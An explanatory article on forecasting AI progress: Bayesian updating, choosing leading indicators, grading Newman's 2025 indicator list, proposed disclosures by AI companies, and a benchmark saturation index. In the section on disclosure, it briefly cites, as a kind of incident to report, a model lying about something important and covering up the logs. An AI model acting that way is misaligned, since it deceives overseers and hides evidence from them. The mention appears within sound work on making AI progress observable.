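# Leading indicators of AI progress: which signals should change a forecast, and by how much

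## What a forecast of AI progress is and how evidence changes it

Forecasting AI progress means putting dates and probabilities on what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do and what will happen in the world as a result. Forecasts by researchers, companies, investors and governments differ by decades. Some of the difference comes from how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. The survey's median date for the "full automation of labor" was 2116.

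Forecasts that reach only a few months or years ahead have one advantage over longer-range forecasts, which is that evidence arrives while there is still time to use it. When a new model comes out, a test score jumps, or a company publishes its revenue, the forecaster has to decide whether to change the forecast and by how much. That requires a reasonably clear idea of what is being forecast and a rule for updating the forecast.

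### Scores, milestones and effects

The narrowest kind of forecast is of a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Scores are convenient to forecast because the answer will be a published number. Six benchmarks come up often.

| Benchmark | What a model has to do | Score at time of forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
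|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Solve extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix 500 real problems reported in Python software projects | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level academic questions from many disciplines | – | – | – |
| RE-Bench | Make headway on seven open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
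| Cybench | Break into programs in tasks from professional security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Do 361 simple computer chores, such as adding page numbers to a document | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |

The figures come from an AI Digest survey in which 421 people made forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared the answers with what happened. The survey did not ask about Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI's o3 model, which appeared around the time of the survey, had already raised the top scores to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. These scores are long out of date as a measure of the best models, but the forecasts look respectable except on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

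A capability milestone is a broader target, a claim about what AI can do regardless of which test shows it. One example is the Automated Coder, from the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. No single test score is enough to determine whether that point has come.

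A forecast of AI progress can also cover effects on the world, such as revenue, jobs, economic growth and public opinion. The AI Digest's forecasters did worse on these. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and it was actually $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure was out of date, which explains some of the miss, but Epoch AI points out that even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion. The forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

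So a forecaster can predict benchmark scores accurately and still overestimate or underestimate AI's effects on the world. One reason is that benchmark tasks differ from real work. They are mostly well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, as Lee (2026) observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, while in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing or whether somebody has done it well. Another reason is that people may take time to put a new ability to productive use. Sarma and colleagues recall that productivity gains from electrifying American factories trailed the first adoption by two to four decades. They also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, so that lag may be a poor guide to AI's. Still, as they point out, a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until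 2045 could both be right.

*Disagreements on AGI timelines* (Erdil and Barnett) is a conversation between two researchers then at Epoch AI. In it, Matthew Barnett was only 70 to 80% sure that, even given a cheap AI system as good as humans at everything, the economy would grow by more than 30% a year. Barnett therefore expected the growth to come later than the capability, with a median of 10 to 15 years or less for the capability and 20 years or slightly more for the growth.

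The weakening follows from the arithmetic of probability. Suppose news about a capability bears on an effect only by way of that capability. Then:

change in P(effect) = change in P(capability) × [P(effect if capability) − P(effect if no capability)]

When the probability of a benchmark score changes, the probability of a later milestone changes by that amount times the difference between the milestone's probability with the score and without it. This difference can't exceed 1 and is nearly always well below it. Suppose a strong result raises the probability of a 90% score next year from 50% to 90%, a move of 40 points. If a job milestone has a 50% chance given that score and 10% without it, its probability rises by 40 × 0.4 = 16 points. If an economic effect has a 75% chance given the milestone and 5% without it, its probability rises by 16 × 0.7, or about 11 points. A forecaster who raises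 all three by 40 points is assuming that each happens only if the others do.

### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Signals also differ in timing. A leading indicator tends to change before the outcome being forecast, a coincident indicator changes along with it, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. If the outcome is widespread use of AI in ordinary work, a plausible leading indicator is a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. AI companies' revenue is a roughly coincident indicator, since customers pay as they use AI, while national productivity statistics are a lagging one.

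These labels depend on both the signal and the outcome being forecast. Revenue may well be a leading indicator of job losses. For sudden gains in capability, Sarma and colleagues identify the degree to which AI is speeding up AI research as the most relevant leading indicator. They caution, however, that just keeping up the present pace of progress may require more automation of research.

A signal that looks like a leading indicator may not be one. OpenAI built GDPval, a benchmark of realistic job tasks from across the US economy, at great expense and with hundreds of experts. It seemed as likely as any benchmark to give early warning of automation. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the human experts soon after GDPval's release, yet the economic effects were still muted in February 2026. The article treats this as a failure of the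 indicator. That conclusion may be premature, because a few months of muted effects can't distinguish a signal with a long lead from one with no lead. But forecasters can't use a signal to predict a date unless they know how long its lead is, and nobody knows that yet for most AI signals.

### Three rival hypotheses

Evidence is only informative when we can use it to compare at least two explanations. Three hypotheses are enough for most arguments about near-term AI. The fast hypothesis is that capability grows quickly, the slow hypothesis is that it grows slowly, and the gap hypothesis is that test scores grow quickly while usefulness on real work lags. All three are simplifications, and the views of the people discussed below only roughly match them.

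The AI Futures Project is the clearest case of the fast view. Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the project moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Later that year METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and the group moved its forecast earlier again. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland as shifting his median for a "Superhuman AI Researcher" from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi thinks the chance of reaching that milestone in 2027 is somewhat less than even, which is still a fast view by most standards.

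Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus expect slow progress. According to Sarma and colleagues, LeCun argues that language models lack a model of the world and the capacity to plan, and he said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", possibly much longer. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to reading too much into METR's time horizons because they cover only software tasks and because a 50% success rate is a low standard for anything that has to be reliable. The simplest slow hypothesis, that scores also rise slowly, fits the table above badly. Marcus defends a subtler version, that the gains are real but narrow, which is close to the third view.

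Ege Erdil has made the fullest case for the gap. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) argues that no benchmark captures the ability to automate remote work, so no trend in scores can be used to date it. Erdil prefers to use revenue. If full automation of remote work corresponds to about $20 trillion a year, a straight extrapolation of the chipmaker Nvidia's sales reaches that level in seven or eight years. Erdil's median was longer, at about 20 years, because growth that steep usually slows, as it did for internet companies after 2000. Erdil still expects large gains from AI in the long run. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) faults economists for assuming that future systems will be better versions of present ones, when most of the gains should come from tasks that AI cannot yet do.

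More recent data from AI companies is further evidence of the gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, uses data that OpenAI and Google published in late 2026. It finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real internal tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after Naam adjusted the figure upward) and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Revenue is evidence against the gap. In the conversation with Barnett, Erdil admitted to having been too pessimistic about the growth of AI companies' sales, and considered that more informative than any progress in mathematics or coding.

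### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule for updating is a theorem of probability, Bayes' rule, and it is easiest to use with odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p* to 1 − *p*, so 80% is 4 to 1. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability a hypothesis has before the evidence, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

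For example, a forecaster might consider the fast and slow hypotheses equally likely, leaving out the gap hypothesis for now, so the odds are 1 to 1. Before the next model comes out, the forecaster estimates that it has a 60% chance of completing a certain week-long software project if the fast hypothesis is true, and a 15% chance if the slow one is. If the model then completes the project, the likelihood ratio is 60/15 = 4, the posterior odds are 4 to 1, and the probability of the fast hypothesis rises from 50% to 80%.

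A more sceptical colleague who started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and accepted the same ratio would end at odds of 4 to 9, or about 31%. The two agree about the evidence and have made no mistake, but they reach different conclusions because they started from different probabilities. This kind of disagreement is common in AI forecasting, and people often mistake it for bad faith.

If the model had failed, the first forecaster would have dropped from 50% to 32%, because the chances of failure were 40% and 85%, a ratio of about 0.47. (Weighted by how likely each result was, the 80% and the 32% average back to 50%.) It is easy to forget to update when something doesn't happen, because non-events get little news coverage. After *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue between Erdil, Kokotajlo and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, one participant reported evidence of both kinds. AI agents had advanced on benchmarks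 about twice as fast as this person expected, which was evidence for shorter timelines. But no off-the-shelf assistant had appeared that could book flights and do the shopping, which the participant called "at least some evidence for longer timelines".

The rule can also be used in reverse, to check whether someone's change of mind was proportionate to the evidence. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises the probability of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. That change implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, so the writer must think the new evidence is a little more than twice as probable in a world heading for full automation by then as in one that is not. The update sounds more modest in this form than when described as a doubling of the probability.

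### Impressive evidence that changes nothing

If the evidence is equally probable under every hypothesis, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior equals the prior, however astonishing the evidence is. People tend to judge a result against what they thought possible a few years ago, but the update depends only on the hypotheses still in contention, and the result may have been likely under all of them. Another near-perfect score on a benchmark where the top models are already close to the ceiling is evidence of this kind.

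More commonly, a signal changes the odds between some hypotheses but not others. Suppose the fast, slow and gap hypotheses start at one third each, and the best score on a hard mathematics benchmark then rises by 30 points in a year. For illustration, the probability of such a jump might be 80% under fast, 80% under gap and 20% under slow. Multiplying each prior by its probability and rescaling to total 100% gives 44% for fast, 44% for gap and 11% for slow. Fast and gap are still equally likely, and ten more jumps of the same kind would not change that. Reading such a jump as proof that AI is about to transform the economy ignores the gap hypothesis, under which the jump was just as likely.

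Whether a signal is informative depends on what the forecaster already believes. When people shortened their timelines after METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, Zvi complained that OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing that pace for months, so the report should have surprised nobody. He was right about readers who already trusted the companies, for whom the likelihood ratio was close to 1. But the report was evidence for readers who suspected the companies of exaggerating, because an outside evaluator would probably have produced a lower estimate if they had been.

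## Choosing which signals to watch

The value of evidence depends on how differently rival hypotheses predict it, so a forecaster can choose useful signals before any arrive. The forecaster writes down the hypotheses, lists what each one predicts by a certain date, and keeps the signals on which the predictions differ. Listing dated predictions takes the most work, and most public forecasts leave it out.

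In March 2025, Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027, but it made almost no predictions about the months in between. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by Ryan Greenblatt, fills in a timeline. Greenblatt worked backwards from March 2027, using the sequence of events in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* and compressing it to 60% of its length. On that schedule, AI would make Anthropic's research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost three times by June and five times by September, and would do essentially all their work by December. Greenblatt himself expected a speedup of only about 1.75 times by the end of 2026. The two forecasts start close together and are far apart a year later, so a measurement of engineers' speed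 would distinguish between them much better in the autumn of 2026 than in the spring.

Greenblatt also wrote down the updates in advance. If events matched the aggressive schedule through June 2026, the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 would rise from about 6% to about 15%, which implies a likelihood ratio of roughly 2.8. The ratio is fairly low, even though the evidence would closely fit the rival forecast, because Greenblatt expected further delays between automating engineering and reaching powerful AI, and the June milestones would provide little evidence about those delays.

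### Five tests for a signal

The most important test of a signal is its likelihood ratio, which a forecaster has to work out both for the signal appearing and for it not appearing. Suppose, for illustration, that the fast and slow hypotheses are equally likely and the forecaster is considering two signals for the coming year: an AI agent runs a small shop at a profit for six months, and a new model sets a record on a well-known coding benchmark.

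| Signal | Probability if fast | Probability if slow | Ratio if it appears | P(fast) afterwards | Ratio if it does not | P(fast) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable shop | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 75% | 0.50 | 33% |
| Benchmark record | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 53% | 0.33 | 25% |

A new record barely changes the forecast, because it was very likely either way. A year without a record would be stronger evidence for the slow hypothesis than a year without a profitable shop. It would also be rare, with only a 10% chance of happening. To compare the signals before knowing the results, we can calculate how far each one will move the forecast on average:

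average change in P(fast) = 2 × p × (1 − p) × |P(signal if fast) − P(signal if slow)|

Here *p* is the prior probability of the fast hypothesis. The shop moves the forecast by 20 percentage points on average, and the record moves it by 5. The formula uses the difference between the two probabilities, so a high ratio alone doesn't make a signal worth watching. A signal with a 5% chance of appearing under the fast hypothesis and a 0.5% chance under the slow one has a ratio of 10 if it appears, but it moves the forecast by only about 2 points on average because it rarely appears.

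The next test is lead time, because even a clear signal is useless if it arrives after the decision. Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, discussed this problem in an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. She said that if AI companies found they were making discoveries faster than before, that would be "a very late but also very clear signal". Sceptics can more easily dismiss earlier signals as unrealistic, and she had trouble finding any that were both early and convincing.

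Outsiders also have to be able to see the signal. Suppose the company whose agent runs the shop would announce a success only a third of the time. The probability of an announcement is then 0.2 under the fast hypothesis and about 0.07 under the slow one. An announcement still triples the odds, but silence lowers the probability of the fast hypothesis only to 46%, instead of 33%. Secrecy therefore mostly weakens the evidence we get from not seeing a success.

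Gaming does the opposite and weakens good news. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review recorded in July 2026, Wiblin observes that AI companies tend to make very large gains on any narrow skill they concentrate on. If targeted training could produce the shop result in half the cases where it would not otherwise have occurred, the probabilities would rise to 0.8 and 0.6, and the ratio would fall from 3 to 1.33. Benchmarks are especially vulnerable to gaming because they give companies a specific target to train for.

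Finally, forecasters should fix the threshold in advance, or they will adjust it to fit what happened. In January 2026 Cotra chose five kinds of task and wrote down two thresholds for each, one she thought AI had an 80% chance of reaching by the end of the year and one she gave a 20% chance. Using a pair reveals surprises in both directions. She scored them that August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence. AI had beaten a Pokémon game and achieved a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as she had expected. It was far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, which she had considered unlikely.

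Even so, several results were unclear. AI seemed to have every skill needed to organise a child's birthday party, but Cotra knew of no documented case, and the two AI models that helped her score the results gave different answers. Another threshold was writing a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue could publish. AI had settled more than a dozen open questions by then, but people objected that it could not explain the results well enough to write the papers. Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, so she counted the threshold as beaten "in spirit". She also decided her two thresholds for video had been too close together.

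Cotra estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. She did not automatically raise her probabilities for much more extreme events, partly because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which are also easier for AI. Precise thresholds can therefore bias a list of signals towards what AI does well. One remedy is to include some messy tasks and name in advance who will judge them.

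These tests also help assess signals that other people propose. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink their longer timelines if AI can complete multiweek software projects by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Outsiders can observe the software trigger, but it needs a success rate, because completing one project in 20 is very different from completing 19. The research trigger needs a unit, because AI could reach half of the tasks, half of the working hours and half of the useful results years apart.

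### Newman's fast and slow scenarios

The blogger Steve Newman followed much the same procedure in January 2025 in *Are we on the brink of AGI?*, also published on the forum LessWrong as *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*. Newman defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. The essay describes the slowest and fastest routes to AGI that Newman could defend, leaving aside catastrophes and deliberate pauses.

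In Newman's slow scenario, making models larger improves them less than it used to. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, keep scoring higher, but only on self-contained tasks with clear right answers. The benefit is limited because such tasks are only part of most jobs. If AI does half of somebody's work ten times as fast, the person's overall speed rises by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8, and even a thousandfold speedup on that half would leave it just below 2. By 2035 AI has changed many industries but hasn't upended society as a whole. Despite its name, this scenario is closer to the gap hypothesis than to the slow hypothesis, so benchmark scores do little to distinguish it from Newman's fast scenario.

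In the fast scenario, AI generates its own training data and makes AI researchers more productive, and these gains compound. Several breakthroughs follow, probably including continual learning (the ability to keep learning from experience after training). Even in this scenario, Newman found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without unusual luck. The table shows what the two scenarios imply for each item on Newman's list, with overlapping items merged.

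| Signal | Fast scenario | Slow scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning beyond maths and code | Another major step in 2025; methods carry over to tasks without clear right answers | Scores rise, but the gains stay within self-contained tasks |
| Agents in open environments | Mixed results in 2025, wide use in 2026 | Poor results in 2025; the "year of the agent" still to come well after 2030 |
| Long tasks | People hand over tasks of several hours, then longer ones | Tasks of more than a few hours prove especially difficult |
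| Adoption beyond early users | AI adapts to a job as a new employee would | Use spreads unevenly as people learn to carve out tasks for AI |
| Robustness | Fewer silly mistakes, more resistance to trickery | Distraction and trickery remain a problem |
| Larger models | A larger model brings broad gains, preferably by the end of 2025 | Larger models arrive in 2025 or 2026 with modest gains |
| Capital spending | Continues to grow geometrically | May pause at some point |
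| Breakthroughs | At least one a year as important as reasoning models | One every few years |

In the fast scenario, Newman expected major progress on many of these in 2025 and on "more or less all of them" in 2026.

### Grading the list in late 2026

Task length separated the scenarios best. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, the best models often completed software tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. In December 2025, programmers began letting Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 work for 10 or 20 hours to build whole games and apps from a short prompt. That was much more probable under the fast scenario than under the slow one, and Wiblin thought useful agents had come about a year earlier than he would have guessed. However, these were mostly well-specified software tasks, and the gap hypothesis also allows for models doing well on those.

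Agents in open environments deserve only half a mark. They passed in software, but their record elsewhere is weak. Wiblin describes two businesses that the company Andon Labs put under AI management. The AI manager of a café in Stockholm found electricity and broadband suppliers, applied for outdoor seating and hired two baristas. But it sometimes failed to order the day's food, and it bought 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The balance of the other business, a shop in San Francisco, fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three. Most new cafés run by people fail too, so the losses alone are not very strong evidence. A bigger problem is that Newman's item combined wide adoption, planning over several hours, work without clear right answers and resistance to scams, so it was always likely to end in a partial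 pass that both sides could claim.

Whether reasoning models seem to have generalised beyond maths and code depends on when you check. At the end of 2025, FrontierMath scores were still far from the "unambiguously superhuman" results that Newman had given as a possible sign of fast progress. Reasoning models also seemed to generalise less than people had hoped. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recounts how, in the second half of 2025, timelines became longer than they had been before reasoning models existed. Anyone who had applied Newman's 2025 deadline strictly would have moved towards the slow scenario just as programmers were discovering that agents worked. Forecasts need deadlines so that they can be graded, but a result that arrives slightly late shouldn't be treated as if it had never arrived.

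Newman's wording combines two things that the 2026 evidence separates, a task's subject and its messiness. GDPval's job tasks cover 44 occupations, and by mid-2026 AI graders preferred the human expert's answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time. On AA-Briefcase, a newer test built around a month of messy office work, Fable 5 completed everything in a task only about 3% of the time. Reasoning has therefore spread well beyond maths and code, but mainly to other tasks that somebody has already defined clearly. The remaining disagreement among forecasters is about messiness. Wiblin wants to know whether the performance gap between clean and messy tasks is widening or narrowing, but he knows of no test that can measure it.

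Capital spending did little to distinguish the scenarios. Wiblin puts it at perhaps $600 billion for 2026, which fits the fast scenario. But another year of growth also fits the slow scenario, which had only a possible pause with no date. Newman valued this signal partly as a sign of the big companies' confidence, but a sceptical forecaster wants to check that confidence against other evidence.

Larger models were not a much better signal. Anthropic's Mythos, which Wiblin reports may be five times the size of its predecessors, delivered about six months of progress in three. It came after Newman's preferred date, and both scenarios allowed for a larger model in 2026, differing only on how much improvement it would bring. The essay is also inconsistent, because its fast scenario attributes progress to models of constant or shrinking size. A forecaster who had derived the list from the scenarios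 would probably have left out larger models.

Three items were too vague to grade. Robustness had no threshold, and "fewer silly mistakes" is true of almost every new model. Adoption beyond early users also had no threshold. Millions of people tried agents in 2026, but that doesn't show that the agents adapted to their jobs as new employees would. Newman added that slow adoption because of regulation or entrenched interests would not necessarily count against fast progress. This is reasonable, but it means that slow adoption could almost always be explained away, so it would have been weak evidence against fast progress.

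Breakthroughs would be a stronger signal if it were clearer what counts as one. If they arrive at random, at an average of one a year, the chance of seeing none in two years is about 14%. At one every three years, it is about 51%, so two years without a breakthrough would favour the slow scenario by nearly 4 to 1. Newman's main definition requires a fundamentally new technique, but a footnote allows that steady improvement might count if it crossed an important threshold. Claude Opus 4.5 meets the footnote's definition but probably not the main one. Wiblin saw no progress on continual learning, and the best explanation he had found for the new agents was more data, computing power and use of existing training methods.

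That explanation fits neither scenario well. In the slow one, agents stay unreliable until new breakthroughs come, and in the fast one, the breakthroughs come and make agents useful. Instead, agents seem to have become useful for a large class of work without any visible breakthrough. A forecaster who had divided all the probability between Newman's two scenarios would have left none for this outcome, which is a good reason to reserve some for "none of the above".

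A more serious omission was how much AI was speeding up AI research. Newman thought this was probably the most important question, but left it off the list because people outside the companies might not be able to see it. A commenter on LessWrong objected that even a tenfold boost to the productivity of researchers at a company like OpenAI, which the commenter considered about 20% likely by January 2027, would apparently not have changed Newman's forecast much. The objection is fair because a list restricted to public signals can miss what it is supposed to detect, though adding a signal that forecasters can't observe would not help either.

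### What AI companies could disclose

Cotra proposes making the companies' internal signals observable. She recently finished third among people predicting AI capabilities in 2025, according to *Beyond benchmarks*, Mogensen and Stockton's summary of her interview.

AI companies normally publish benchmark results when they release a model. A company well ahead of its competitors could therefore use its best model for its own research and release one that was only slightly better than theirs. Public scores would look ordinary while progress inside the company accelerated. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra proposed that companies publish their highest internal scores on hacking, software engineering and autonomy every three months, even if they release nothing. She added that reporting on release day might be enough if companies also guaranteed that their internal models were not far ahead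 of their public ones. At present, a quarter with no new scores may mean that nothing improved or only that nothing was released, and a fixed schedule would help forecasters tell which.

Cotra did not think benchmark scores alone would persuade anyone to raise an alarm, and she wanted figures on how companies use AI internally. One is the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. Companies already like to announce how much of their code AI writes, but Redwood Research considers that a poor measure because it has no clear relationship to useful output. Including review helps indicate whether a company trusts AI enough to take people out of the process. If people still have to approve everything, they limit how fast research can go.

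This measure also has a weakness, which is that it can rise without any gain in capability. A company could split routine edits into many small pull requests, or drop human review under commercial pressure before its AI was good enough to replace it. Outsiders might still want to know about such a rise for other reasons.

Cotra's broader proposal is to track how much high-level decision-making authority companies give to AI in practice, including management and approval. This would probably be the most informative measure for the fast hypothesis, since research can't accelerate very far while people make all the decisions, but it is also the least well defined. A usable version might list specific decisions, such as which experiments to run or how to divide computing power, and record which ones AI can make without a person's approval. Cotra also asked for staff surveys, the results of any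 internal trials of AI tools, and reports of serious incidents, such as a model lying about something important and covering up the logs.

Companies have reasons to refuse to disclose this information. The rate at which a company is finding better algorithms is more sensitive than its benchmark scores. Cotra explained that a high rate attracts imitators, a low rate worries investors, and incident reports are embarrassing. Sarma and colleagues see a collective action problem, in which no company wants to disclose first, and suggest voluntary industry commitments or information-sharing agreements arranged by governments. Cotra considered having a third party combine the companies' figures into an anonymous industry total, but there are so few leading companies that people could probably guess whose figures were whose.

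Companies could also report confidentially to a government body. They might disclose more if competitors and investors would never see the figures. Wiblin pointed out in the interview that governments already have similar powers, and that the Australian Productivity Commission, where he once worked, could demand almost any document from any company in the country. Mogensen and Stockton compare the idea to a central bank's power to collect confidential information from financial institutions.

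Cotra preferred publication for two reasons. First, the right indicators are still changing, and she doubted that an agency with 10 or even 50 people on the problem could interpret them fast enough without outside researchers. Second, a warning has to convince people who were not expecting it. She thought it would be very powerful if a well-known sceptic such as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan examined the data and concluded that the danger was real, which could not happen if only officials had access. She did not think leaks would be an adequate substitute, because rumours in San Francisco have little influence on governments in Washington, London or Brussels.

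Cotra's argument about interpretation is persuasive while nobody knows which figures matter. The central bank comparison works less well here, because bank supervisors have decades of experience with the ratios they collect. But publication would also give companies more reason to game the figures, and they would resist most strongly over the most informative ones. Cotra accepted that a confidential report would still be better than none, though it would be of little use to an outside forecaster unless the agency published its conclusions. She also didn't think it was worth insisting on the whole package or nothing. Quarterly benchmark scores would be the easiest to start with, since companies already publish such scores and would lose only the choice of when to release them.

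## Testing whether a benchmark is saturated

Publishing scores regularly would help only while benchmarks can still distinguish between the best models, and many no longer can. A score may stop rising because the models have stopped improving or because the test can no longer measure their improvement. A forecaster who confuses the two will update in the wrong direction, for example by treating a broken test as evidence that AI has slowed down.

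*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) defines saturation exactly, gives a way to measure it, and applies both to 60 language model benchmarks.

### Saturation and stagnation

Under one definition, a benchmark is saturated when chance alone could explain the differences between the top models' scores and those scores are close to the ceiling, the highest score a model could realistically get. If chance could explain the differences but the scores are well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated.

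The test for saturation doesn't use human performance, because models that all beat people may still differ a lot from one another, and good human baselines are often missing.

The distinction matters because stagnation can end when a new type of model solves problems that no earlier model could, and the scores spread out again. Akhtar and colleagues mention reasoning models and models with tools as examples. Scores on a saturated benchmark have almost no room left to spread out. It can be hard to tell which condition a benchmark is in, because most benchmarks contain some questions with wrong answer keys or unfair grading. This puts the true ceiling somewhere below 100%, but nobody knows exactly where.

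### The saturation index

To measure how tightly the top models cluster, Akhtar and colleagues compare the best score with the fifth best. They begin with the uncertainty in each score. If a model answers *n* questions and gets a fraction *s* of them right, the usual standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n). It estimates how much the score would vary if the benchmark had contained a different set of similar questions. Akhtar and colleagues replace *n* with a smaller "effective" number of questions, n^α, where α is 0.5 by default. The rest follows in three steps:

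standard error of the gap = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n^α )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the gap

S = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models, measured in standard errors. S, the saturation index, runs from 0 to 1. It is 1 if the two models tie, 0.37 if the gap is one standard error, and 0.02 if the gap is two. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very low if the index is below 0.01, low from 0.01 to 0.3, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, high from 0.7 to 0.9, and very high from 0.9 up.

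They shrink *n* because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the full *n*, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and rarely count as saturated.

The choice of α matters a great deal. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, the best model scores 94%, and the fifth-best scores 90%.

| Step | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of questions | 22.4 | 500 |
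| Standard error of the gap | 8.1 points | 1.7 points |
| R | 0.49 | 2.34 |
| S | 0.78 (high) | 0.004 (very low) |

The scores are the same in both columns. R² is proportional to n^α, so with n = 500, raising α from 0.5 to 1 multiplies R² by √500, or about 22, and the exponential turns that into a huge change in the index.

Akhtar and colleagues tested this sensitivity on their own data by raising α to 1. The ranking of the benchmarks changed little (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category. They take the stable ranking as reassurance, and it does help anyone who wants to know which of two benchmarks is more saturated. But a forecaster usually wants to know whether one particular benchmark is still usable, and can't determine that from the index without an argument for one value of α.

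α = 1 is the textbook choice for testing only whether one model really scores higher than another. The example's gap of 2.34 standard errors exceeds the usual 95% confidence cut-off of 1.96, so the leader is probably better on questions of this kind. This calculation is conservative because it treats the two scores as independent, although both models answered the same questions. Suppose the leader solved 30 questions that the fifth model missed, and the fifth model solved 10 that the leader missed. The net difference of 20 questions has a standard error of about √40, or 6.3 questions, so the gap is more than three standard errors.

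There are also reasons to count fewer than 500 questions. Models tend to get questions from the same source right or wrong together, and companies test their models under different conditions. But these reasons don't justify a square root in particular, and Akhtar and colleagues present α = 0.5 as a practical compromise.

They describe five benchmarks in detail. The final column below applies the same formula with α = 1 to their published figures.

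| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, best to fifth | S (α = 0.5) | S (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, regularly refreshed) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common errors) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
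| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

LiveBench has the highest index, although its top models scored only about 79%, compared with 98.2% to 99.2% for the top models on MATH-500. The index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation because it uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, which puts the best model at the ceiling on every benchmark. It measures how closely scores cluster, and they cluster in both cases. Akhtar and colleagues make this point about LiveBench, which they consider stagnated. A forecaster therefore has to investigate the ceiling separately.

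Akhtar and colleagues' categories fit awkwardly with their own test, under which models are indistinguishable if R is below 1.96. An R of 1.96 gives an index of about 0.02. The top models on Humanity's Last Exam have an R of 1.23, so they count as indistinguishable, yet Akhtar and colleagues describe the benchmark as strongly discriminating. An 11-point gap over 2,500 questions is surely a real difference, so the description is right and the default α is too small for this case.

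### What makes benchmarks saturate

To assemble the 60 benchmarks, the researchers reviewed 61 documents that AI companies published with their models between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that companies used repeatedly and that had clear scoring and reasonably current leaderboards, then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. At the default α, 29 of the 60 had a high or very high index, 14 of them very high. Given the LiveBench case, some of the 29 have probably stagnated rather than saturated.

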